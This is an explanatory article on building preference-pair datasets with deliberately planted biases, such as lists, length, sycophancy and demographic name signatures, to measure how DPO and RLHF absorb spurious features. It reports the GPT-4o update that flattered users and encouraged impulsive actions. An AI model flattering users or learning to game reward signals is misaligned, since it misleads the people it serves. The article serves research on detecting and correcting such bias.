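# Training alignment methods on preference data with controlled biases

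## Preference pairs, DPO and the reason to plant a bias

Developers build a chat model by pre-training a neural network to predict text, then shaping how it answers in later stages called post-training. Much of post-training relies on comparisons, in which a person or another AI model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The prompt and its two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, form a preference pair. Training on many thousands of pairs makes the model more likely to write answers like the chosen ones.

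But people pick answers for many reasons, some of which have nothing to do with quality. An answer may win because it is longer, has bullet points or agrees with the person who asked. Researchers call such a property a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but does not make the answer better. In a controlled-bias study, they deliberately make the labels favour a spurious feature at a known strength, train a model on those labels and measure how much of the feature appears in the model's behaviour.

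### Where the pairs come from

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down everything people value as one formula for a model to maximise. Comparisons work well partly because judging which of two answers is better is far easier than writing a good one. Typically a labeller sees two responses side by side and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale allows a tie, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Anthropic's early work used eight points but reduced each rating to a binary signal before training, so strong and very weak preferences got the same label.

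Other pairs come from ratings. UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model scored several responses to each prompt, uses the top-rated response as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without a judge.

The chosen response in a preference pair is only better than its partner, and both may be wrong. Outsiders also seldom get to inspect the human data behind a working model. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released fully open human preference data along with their collection methods.

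### From pairs to a trained model

Nearly all of these methods share one assumption about how labels arise, the Bradley-Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, a single number for how good it is, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

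Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$. The probability of this is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. The reward difference equals the log-odds that the labeller prefers $y_1$, and researchers often state the strength of a planted bias in log-odds too. If two responses are otherwise equally good, a bias of strength 1 towards a feature makes the labeller prefer the response with that feature 73% of the time.

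The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes two steps. First, developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a separate network with parameters $\phi$ that gives each response a score. They choose $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser) and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the pairs. The loss shrinks as the winners' scores pull ahead of the losers'.

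In the second step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores. The field calls the language model a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, meaning the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

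The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has drifted from it, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could produce odd responses on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the penalised goal has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

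$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But it depends on the prompt alone, so both responses in a pair share it, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. What remains is $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability since the reference policy:

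$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the implicit reward. It does the job of the reward model's score, but it comes straight from the policy. The loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) compares the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, again averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

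In the original recipe, the two responses come from the reference policy. Many teams instead reuse public pairs that other models wrote. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the chosen responses so that the reference policy is close to the data. This step needs care when the pairs contain a planted bias, because if 70% of the chosen responses contain a list, fine-tuning on them teaches the model to write lists before DPO begins.

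### One pair, worked through

Suppose the prompt asks why bread goes stale. Response A explains, correctly, that the starch recrystallises, and sets this out as a bulleted list. Response B is a plain paragraph that blames drying alone. The annotator picks A. Partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$ and natural logarithms, the numbers might be:

| Response | Log-probability, trained policy | Log-probability, reference policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
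|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | −60 | −62 | +2 | +0.2 |
| B (rejected) | −55 | −52 | −3 | −0.3 |

The difference in implicit reward is 0.5, so the model's probability for the recorded label is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. The loss was 0.69 at the start of training, when the two policies were identical and the difference was 0. Response B still has the higher log-probability (−55 against −60), but DPO ranks it lower because the implicit reward depends only on the change from the reference.

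The next update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, with a gradient proportional to $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$. If the annotator had picked B, the loss would be 0.97 and this factor would be 0.62. Pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels therefore get more weight, which helps when the label is right and hurts when it is wrong.

Suppose the annotator preferred response A because it was a list and never checked the chemistry. Every number above would stay the same, because the label records only which response won, not why. The update raises the probability of the whole response, including both the bullet marks and the content about starch. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the example of annotators who consistently favour answers signed with names from one demographic group. DPO then rewards the signature as though it were a sign of quality. A single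 pair does little harm, but over thousands of pairs the model learns to favour a feature that keeps appearing in the winning responses, independently of the rest of their content.

Several other methods come up in studies of planted bias. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token, without using rejected responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, samples responses from the policy, scores them and limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt and treats each as good or bad according to how its score compares with the group's average. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, without training the policy. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)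 uses single responses marked good or bad, such as by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it needs no pairs.

### Noise is not bias

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) distinguishes three ways labels go wrong: reversed labels, where the annotator prefers the worse response; ties, where the interface forces an arbitrary choice; and noisy labels, which match the true preference only with some probability. For a study of bias, it matters more whether the errors depend on what the responses contain. Suppose there are 1,000 discordant pairs, where only one response has a list, and the response with the list is better in exactly half of them.

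- Random label noise: flip 200 labels at random, and the list still wins about 500 times.
- Systematic bias: flip 200 labels from "no list" to "list", and the list wins 700 times.

Both datasets have 800 correct labels, so a check of overall label accuracy would not distinguish them. The random flips make good and bad responses harder to tell apart, and Luo and colleagues found that the quality of DPO's results falls steadily as the share of flipped labels grows. But only the biased flips create a preference for lists, with log-odds of about 0.85. In ten times as much data from the same source, the list would still win 70% of the time. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that, for a simplified class of policies, more data from the same distribution does not reduce the model's dependence on a spurious feature.

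The same reasoning applies to biases that nobody would think to look for. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators who work under strain may start to reward different things. These shifts average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but if they persist in one direction, they survive averaging even when the annotators never influence one another. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not show that the effect exists.

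Some simulated evidence points the same way. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) describes models that learn to predict human ratings from the scores of several AI judges. When the researchers corrupted the ratings with random noise at 30% contamination, the predictions still explained more than half of the variance in the ratings. Systematic distortions did more damage, and at 50% contamination the figure fell below 40%. The experiment supports the distinction between random noise and systematic bias but doesn't measure the size of the difference, because the two figures come from different levels of contamination. The distortions also affected how annotators used the whole rating scale, not their liking for a particular feature.

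### A case from a real product

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, but no test before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on a mix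 of signals, not with DPO on pairs. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and gives no figure for how much the clicks contributed.

### Why researchers plant a bias

That missing figure is hard to get from natural data, even from a large amount of it. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons in some dataset. Longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for, so some of that advantage is deserved, and perhaps all of it, but it's impossible to tell how much from the votes alone.

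Ferrara and colleagues make this precise. Let $\delta$ equal 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it, and let $\theta$ now stand for the bias that all annotators share. An annotator then acts on the perceived reward $r^*(x,y) + \theta\delta$. If $\theta$ falls by any amount $c$ and the true reward of every response with the feature rises by $c$, the perceived reward does not change, so neither does the probability of any vote. Annotators with a bias of 1.0 towards a worthless feature therefore produce votes with the same probabilities as fair annotators judging a feature worth 1.0. Votes can reveal differences in bias between annotators, but they cannot distinguish a shared bias from the feature's true value.

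Planting a bias avoids this problem because the researcher decides how much the feature should matter and how strongly the labels favour it. Ferrara and colleagues ended each response in UltraFeedback with a signature, using first names that signal a gender and an ethnicity. They then simulated sixty annotators whose average bias towards the favoured names was about 1.0 in log-odds. A signature does not make a response any better, so the model should learn no preference for one name over another. The policy signed evenly before DPO, but afterwards it gave the favoured marker a probability of 0.96. The researchers' proposed correction removed 81 to 95% of that shift, and removing more would clearly have been better.

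One experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a much simpler set-up with no text. Each "response" is a list of 20 random numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them with known weights. A biased teacher labels the pairs using the same weights plus a bias of size $\mu$ in a random direction. At $\mu = 0$ the teacher's weights are the true ones, and as $\mu$ rises, more of its labels disagree with the true rewards. Researchers can vary $\mu$ to see how a method behaves at any level of bias, including none.

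Planting a bias makes the test less realistic. When Ferrara and colleagues turned to MultiPref, a dataset with real annotators, and to length instead of names, their correction removed only about half of the lengthening that DPO had caused. Real bias may be harder to remove, or half of the lengthening may have been a fair response to fuller answers, in which case removing all of it would have been a mistake. MultiPref has no known right answer, so we can't tell which explanation is correct. The planted test was also easier. A signature is a short, separate piece of text that a program can add to any response, while length depends on everything a response contains. The simulated annotators also voted according to the same formula that the correction assumes, quality plus a fixed bonus, which real annotators may not follow.

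## Writing response pairs that differ in one chosen feature

Most features are harder to add than a signature. For these, a builder needs a counterfactual pair, which is two full versions of a response, one with the feature and one without, that are otherwise as alike as possible. If the version with a list is also clearer or has fewer typos, labels that favour lists will also favour clarity or good spelling, and researchers can't tell which of these the model learned.

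### Rewriting with a language model

The most flexible method is to have a language model rewrite a response, given the prompt and an instruction. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to make a response longer or more positive, for example, without changing anything else. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

Having a language model rewrite responses suits tone, jargon and other features that no simple program can edit, but the model usually changes other things too. GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time, whatever the instruction. When a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers told it not to. Changing the sentiment sometimes changed the facts. For example, a sentence describing potatoes and okra as popular choices was rewritten to say they were unpopular. Some responses also have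 no sensible opposite. After two sentiment rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes asked whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

The wording of the instruction also defines the feature. "More helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" lead to different rewrites, so a builder has to try an instruction, read the results and revise the wording several times.

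### Why RATE rewrites twice

Reber and colleagues wanted to measure how much a feature changes a reward model's score. They showed that comparing an original with its rewrite gives the wrong answer, using a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Fixing the typos probably caused the 2-point rise, but someone comparing only the two scores would attribute it to the first letter.

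Their method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), adds a second rewrite:

1. Take a response and record whether it has the feature.
2. Rewrite it to the opposite state, adding the feature or removing it.
3. Rewrite the result back to the first state.
4. Set the original aside and subtract the score of the rewritten version without the feature from the score of the one with it.
5. Average this difference over many responses.

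In the example, the second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6. The two rewritten versions scored the same, as expected.

A little algebra shows why this works. Let $w$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if not, and let $\xi$ stand for everything else that the rewriter may alter, such as spelling. Suppose that the score for a given prompt is a sum, $f(w) + g(\xi)$. The original has some value $\xi_0$, and each rewrite draws a new $\xi$ from the rewriter's usual range. For an original with the feature, the expected difference after one rewrite is

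$$f(1) - f(0) + g(\xi_0) - \mathbb{E}[g(\xi)]$$

and the last two terms are the error. After two rewrites it is

$$f(1) - f(0) + \mathbb{E}[g(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}[g(\xi)] = f(1) - f(0)$$

The cancellation depends on the rewriter making the same kinds of side changes in both directions, and on those changes affecting the score equally whether or not the feature is present. When Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the RATE estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model and length as the feature. The RATE estimate again stayed near zero, even when every positive review in the data was long and every negative one was short.

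An accurate average is not enough for training pairs, because although the errors cancel over many pairs, any single pair may still differ in features other than the chosen one. Random differences only add noise, but differences that mostly go in one direction introduce a second bias into the labels. Length is a likely problem because models tend to add facts when they lengthen a text and drop facts when they shorten it.

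Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to build pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They started each pair with an ordinary GPT-4o answer, rewrote it to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The version without the feature had always been rewritten one more time than the version with it. If each rewrite polishes the text a little more, the versions without the feature will also be more polished. Starting half the pairs from responses that already have the feature would balance this.

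In their appendix, the instruction for removing list structure asks the model to remove agreeable language, in the same words as the instruction for sycophancy. This may be only a copying error in the paper, but anyone who used that prompt could end up with "plain" versions that still contain lists. A simple script that counts list markers would detect them.

### Edits that a program can make

When the feature is a separate piece of text, a program can add or remove it and leave every other word alone.

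For *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) generated answers with seven open models, picked those that contained bold text, a list, an emoji, a link or another such pattern, and removed the pattern. This gave them 200 pairs per pattern, with the feature where a model would naturally put it. In another of their examples, GPT-4 ranked a solution to a trigonometry problem below a more rigorous one, but above it after bold text was added. The words were the same, so the change in ranking must be due to the formatting or chance.

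Stripping a feature from a response works less well when the feature carries meaning. Deleting a link may remove the source of a claim, and deleting a list's markers may leave disconnected fragments. The responses also come from prompts that tend to elicit the feature, so a result may not hold for other prompts.

Two natural responses, one with the feature and one without, usually differ in other ways too if they are paired without editing. Zhang and colleagues illustrate list bias with two answers to a request for five countries that start with S. One is a numbered list, and the other puts the names on a single line. But the numbered answer also opens with "Sure", and two of its five countries are different.

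The builder can also do the reverse and insert a marker, a short piece of text that adds the feature to any response and leaves the rest unchanged. Ferrara's signatures are one example. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) inserted different numbers of one emoji into the safe and unsafe responses of a safety dataset. They removed every emoji from the safe response to get a matching version without the feature.

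A marker meant to be spurious can turn out to be relevant to the prompt. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built datasets in which correct answers contain a keyword, a date or a special sentence ending and incorrect ones do not. In one example, the question is when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut. The chosen response gives the date, and the rejected one says that he is the youngest Spanish rider to take a pole position. The date is the answer, so it isn't a spurious feature. In another example, the prompt requires every sentence to end with "upon", the ending meant to be irrelevant. To avoid this, a dataset builder can add the marker to a copy of the response and check that the prompt does not call for it.

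Structured items give the most control. The builder generates each response from separate fields and sets their values, as Moya and colleagues did with hotel profiles in which price, distance and star rating mattered but seven other fields did not. A program can replace those seven fields with another hotel's and leave the rest unchanged, so the wording introduces no other differences. Structured items are less realistic, however, because choosing between two hotel profiles is very different from writing an open answer, and a swap may produce a hotel that could not exist. Moya and colleagues leave open how to make reliable pairs of equal quality from natural text.

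### Narrowing the whole dataset

A dataset builder can also restrict the range of prompts or answers across the whole dataset, instead of changing one response in each pair. Shuieh and colleagues made datasets in which every correct answer to a maths problem lay between 1 and 5, and others in which every chosen answer to a question about a document was "no answer". A model trained on such data may learn to guess small numbers or to decline every question.

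This method doesn't produce counterfactual pairs, because the feature belongs to the dataset as a whole. The builder can see its effect only by testing the model on the full range of prompts. The restriction can also bring in other changes. To get a small answer to a problem about baseball cards, Shuieh and colleagues added an instruction to divide the result by 20, a step that ordinary maths problems lack. The chosen response does the division and gets 1, while the rejected one stops just before it, so the pair differs in whether the work is finished.

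### One answer in four versions

Suppose the prompt is "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" A builder wants a plain answer and three variants, each with one added feature.

| Version | Text | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Regular exercise strengthens the heart, builds muscle and reduces stress. | |
| Longer | When people exercise on a regular basis, it strengthens the heart, it also builds muscle, and in addition it reduces stress. | The three claims, with no new facts or examples; prose; neutral tone |
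| List | Regular exercise: • strengthens the heart • builds muscle • reduces stress | The three claims, their order and nearly every word; neutral tone |
| Flattering | What a thoughtful question! Regular exercise strengthens the heart, builds muscle and reduces stress. | The whole plain sentence, word for word |

The list version has the fewest unintended differences, since it loses only the word "and" and some punctuation. The flattering version adds four words to the same answer, so a model trained to favour it might learn to favour length. The builder can fix this by giving the plain version a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Here is the answer." The longer version makes the same three claims in twice as many words, but it is also worse writing.

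Bharadwaj and colleagues give sample answers to the same question, and some of them break these rules. The longer version adds new information, including a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. The flattering version omits the plain version's reference to research. The list version, however, keeps the same three benefits as the prose.

### Checking the pairs

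Two responses that seem equally good to the builder may still differ in quality, so other people should compare a sample of pairs without knowing which feature is under study. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, with ties allowed. Equally good versions would each win about half of the decided pairs, but the longer version won only 34% and the version with jargon won 21%. A builder who labelled those versions as chosen would often reward the worse answer.

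Bharadwaj and colleagues had three judges vote on each pair, counting a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Average agreement ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness. Three judges choosing at random would average 75%, so agreement on length was no better than chance. Low agreement may mean that the versions are about equally good or that the judges were careless. Including a few pairs with an obvious difference in quality would help show which.

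For questions with a right answer, the builder must also check that the edit has not changed the answer a response gives. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite incorrect responses to add features that might mislead an AI judge. The two responses gave the same answer in 6.6% of pairs before the rewriting and 8.5% after it. To build a harder benchmark, they kept only the pairs that a strong model misjudged whichever response came first. Human reviewers found that the two answers were equivalent in 163 of these 1,341 pairs, or 12%. Selecting pairs because a model misjudges them can also select pairs with bad labels, so human review is especially important after such a filter.

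A script should then compare the two versions on everything else that is easy to count: words, sentences, list markers, bold text, typos and common opening phrases. Length needs the most care. In one of Lai and colleagues' tests, the rewrites raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but they also made the incorrect responses about a third longer. When the researchers cut the rewritten responses back to roughly their old length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. Because some of the increase remained, they conclude that length was not the main cause. But truncation removed 18.5 of the 21.5 added percentage points, and it may also have cut off some of the added features, so the cause is unclear. Matching the lengths while writing the pairs would be better than truncating them later.

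The last check is for traces of the rewriting that nobody thought to count. The builder removes the intended feature from both versions of each response and trains a simple classifier to predict which one used to have it. Both versions must be in the training data or both in the test data, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising the topic. Accuracy near 50% on new prompts means the classifier found no leftover pattern, though a larger model may still find one. Accuracy of 80% means the rewriter has left a trace that a preference-trained model could also learn. The words with the most weight in the classifier often show what the trace is.

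Reber and colleagues used a quicker test that needs only a reward model. They scored original responses and the same responses after two rewrites, the first reversing the sentiment and the second restoring it. If the rewriter had changed only the sentiment, the two sets of scores would have matched, but they did not.

### Which features suit this treatment

Bold text, emojis and signatures suit these pairs best because a program can usually remove them without interpreting the response. When Ferrara and colleagues tested their trained models, they stripped the signatures or the Markdown from every response before a reward model scored it, so the removed feature could not affect the score. They could not do the same for length, because no edit makes two responses equally long without changing something else.

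A list of short, parallel points converts well to prose, but a table or a set of numbered steps may lose something. A flattering first sentence is easy to cut, but agreement with a user's mistaken belief is harder to remove because doing so changes what the response claims.

Jargon and vagueness are even more doubtful as spurious features. A vague response leaves out details that the user may need, so people who prefer the specific version are responding to quality. Jargon works as a spurious feature only if the plain version is just as precise and the reader would understand both.

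To lengthen a response, the builder has to choose what to add. Padding makes the response worse, and useful facts make it better. Restating a point probably does the least harm, but it still wastes the reader's time. A study of length should state which kind of lengthening it used and have people rate those pairs. If the added text was padding, the result shows how a model learns to pad and may not apply to responses that are long because they contain more information.

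## Setting the labels so that the size of the bias is known

Builders plant a bias in a set of matched pairs through their choice of which response in each pair to label as chosen. They set the labels in three main ways: reversing existing labels at random, reversing labels in favour of a feature, or having simulated annotators vote. A study has to report which method it used, because the same number of wrong labels can produce different biases.

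### Random flips

The simplest scheme is to take labels treated as correct and flip each one with the same probability. Luo and colleagues did this to 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs at rates of 0, 10, 20 and 30%. They recorded which pairs they flipped but used this record only to evaluate the results.

A study of bias needs randomly flipped labels as a control, even though they introduce no bias. If a model trained with 10% biased flips behaves differently from one trained with 10% random flips, the difference comes from the direction of the flips rather than from wrong labels in general.

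Random flips also weaken any preference that the labels already contain. If a response would have won with probability $p$ and the flip rate is $\epsilon$, it now wins with probability

$$p' = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.73$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this gives 0.64, and the log-odds fall from 1.0 to 0.57. Anyone who adds random noise after planting a bias should therefore measure the size of the bias after adding the noise. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind for clips of behaviour instead of text. The researchers draw each label from a Bradley-Terry probability and then flip it at a fixed rate. They also discard some comparisons, mark near-equal ones as ties and weight the steps of a clip unequally. Because the dataset combines all of these, it is hard to trace an effect to any single kind of noise.

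A fixed flip rate is not very realistic, because people make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the simulated annotator picks the better response with probability $\sigma(c\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in quality and $c$ sets how careful the annotator is. At $c = 0$ the labels are random, and at very large $c$ they are almost always right. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies a similar rule to labels that record which of two pairs shows the stronger preference. These errors are concentrated in close pairs, but they don't bias the labels towards a feature unrelated to quality.

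### Flips in favour of a feature

To plant a bias, the dataset's builder has to flip labels so that they consistently favour the same trait. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used sets of 15,000 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They reversed some labels in one set to favour longer responses, and some in another to favour more sycophantic responses, using ratings from language models to judge sycophancy. This changed 6.56% of the labels in the length set and 4.17% in the sycophancy set.

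Those percentages measure only the bias that the researchers added. The original labels may already have favoured longer responses too often. When people checked 100 random pairs from the original data, they judged 13 of the labels to be wrong, about twice the share that the researchers had flipped for length. The sample is small and those errors need not favour length, but they show why the total bias is less certain when researchers flip real labels than when they set every label from scratch.

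When the rate of flipping depends on a feature, the resulting bias also depends on which response the flips favor. Suppose a builder flips 20% of the labels at random wherever only one response has a list. If lists were winning half of these pairs, the flips remove as many wins as they add, and the labels still show no preference for lists. Luo and colleagues ran a simulation in which flips were most common where an irrelevant feature was large. When the features had a symmetric bell-shaped distribution, these flips distorted the direction of the preference that DPO learned no more than random flips did. When the features were skewed, the flips pulled DPO away from the true preference. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also makes the chance of a flip depend on the content of the pair, and a builder who uses such a model should check which response gains.

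Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, describe biased labels as a mixture:

$$p^{\text{obs}} = (1-\epsilon)\,p^* + \epsilon\,p^b$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability that a response wins under the true preference, $p^b$ is the probability under a biased rule, and $\epsilon$ is now the share of pairs labelled by that rule. If the rule is that the longer response always wins, $p^b$ is 1 for the longer response. Applying the rule to 20% of equal-quality pairs raises the longer response's share of wins from 50% to 60%. The rule reverses only about 10% of the labels, because the longer response would have won half of the pairs it labels anyway, so the same dataset can be described as 20% biased or 10% flipped.

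Afzali and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ in two ways. For length, they kept the number of biased pairs fixed and changed the number of unbiased ones, so a lower $\epsilon$ also meant more data. For harmfulness, they kept the total fixed and changed the mix, which is better for comparing values of $\epsilon$. In both cases, they chose the biased pairs from those with the largest differences in length or harmfulness. Those pairs may have been unusual in other ways, which choosing at random among the discordant pairs would avoid.

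### Annotators with a bonus for the feature

In the third scheme, the builder gives every response a quality value and has simulated annotators vote on the pairs. Each annotator adds a bonus to the quality of any response that has the feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) illustrates the idea with hiring, where evaluators with a gender bias pick men more often when a pair contains a man and a woman. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats all evaluators alike. In the biased version that Ferrara and colleagues use, annotator $k$ has a personal bias $\theta_k$:

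$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

As before, $\delta$ is 1 for a response with the feature and 0 for one without it. When both responses have the feature, or neither does, the bias cancels and only quality counts. In a discordant pair, a bias of 1.0 has these effects:

| Quality of the response with the feature | Chosen by a fair annotator | Chosen by an annotator with a bias of 1.0 |
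|---|---|---|
| Worse by 2 | 12% | 27% |
| Worse by 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Equal | 50% | 73% |
| Better by 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| Better by 2 | 88% | 95% |

The bias multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in every row, but it changes the percentage most when the responses are close. A response worse by 0.5 goes from losing most votes to winning most of them, while one worse by 2 still usually loses.

A bonus and a fixed rule can produce the same vote shares when two responses are equal in quality but different shares when they are not. With equal quality, a bonus of 0.41 gives the response with the feature 60% of the votes, and so does a rule that makes it win in 20% of pairs regardless of quality. But if that response is worse by 3, it gets 7% of the votes under the bonus and 24% under the rule. The bonus resembles an annotator who weighs the feature against quality, while the rule resembles one who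 sometimes considers only the feature.

The votes also have to be random draws. In a second experiment, Min and colleagues simulated labellers who score each response as a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then always choose the higher total. That suited their aim of comparing labelling strategies. But when labellers never vary, the response with the favoured feature wins every pair of equal quality, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 1.0, so the size of the bonus no longer measures how strongly the labels favour the feature.

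### How Ferrara and colleagues built Signed-UltraFeedback

In September 2026, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi used the bonus scheme to build Signed-UltraFeedback, the name-signed corpus they trained their models on. They started with 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs and dropped any with a response under five words, which left 7,177. GPT-4 had scored the quality of each response from 1 to 10 before the signatures existed, so the names can't have influenced the scores.

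The signature is a final line with a first name and a surname. The 89 first names come from published studies of discrimination and word associations, and each signals a gender (woman or man) and a race (black or white), so every signed response has two binary attributes. The two responses in a signed pair share a neutral surname. One unintended difference remains, because one model's tokenizer splits most black-coded names into two or three pieces and keeps nearly every white-coded name whole.

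The corpus mixes three kinds of pairs:

- In 2,887 quality pairs, the two original responses are both unsigned or both have the same name, so only quality can decide the vote.
- In 1,462 swap pairs, one response appears twice under names that differ in gender or race but not both. Quality is exactly equal, so these pairs isolate the bias.
- In 2,828 mixed pairs, the two original responses have names from different groups, so quality and bias compete.

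The researchers then replaced the original labels with votes from sixty simulated annotators. Each pair got four votes, each from an annotator drawn at random. The annotator's log-odds of preferring one response to the other were half the difference in their GPT-4 scores plus a personal bias for each attribute on which the names differed. A bias of 1.0 therefore counts as much as two points on the GPT-4 scale. An annotator with that bias would pick the response with the favoured name 62% of the time even if it scored one point lower, because the log-odds would be −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5.

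There are three classes of twenty annotators. Ferrara and colleagues set an average bias for each class and drew each annotator's bias around that average with a standard deviation of 0.8. In the table, "set" is the average they chose, "drawn" is the average of the twenty biases drawn, and "votes" is the log-odds of the name winning in swap pairs.

| Class | Woman-coded: set | Drawn | Votes | Black-coded: set | Drawn | Votes |
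|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 2.5 | 2.62 | 2.30 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.97 | −0.5 | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 1.0 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.13 | 0.70 |

All three classes favour woman-coded names, but class B is biased against black-coded ones. The researchers built in these preferences, so the corpus can be used to study how a marker in the text affects training, but it is not evidence about human prejudice.

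To ensure the bias entered only through the votes, they also replaced the names with random ones before fine-tuning the reference policy on the responses that won the majority of votes.

### Why disagreement hides part of the bias

The average bias towards black-coded names was 1.13, slightly higher than the 1.00 for woman-coded names. But in the pooled votes on swap pairs, black-coded names won with log-odds of only 0.70, compared with 0.95 for woman-coded names.

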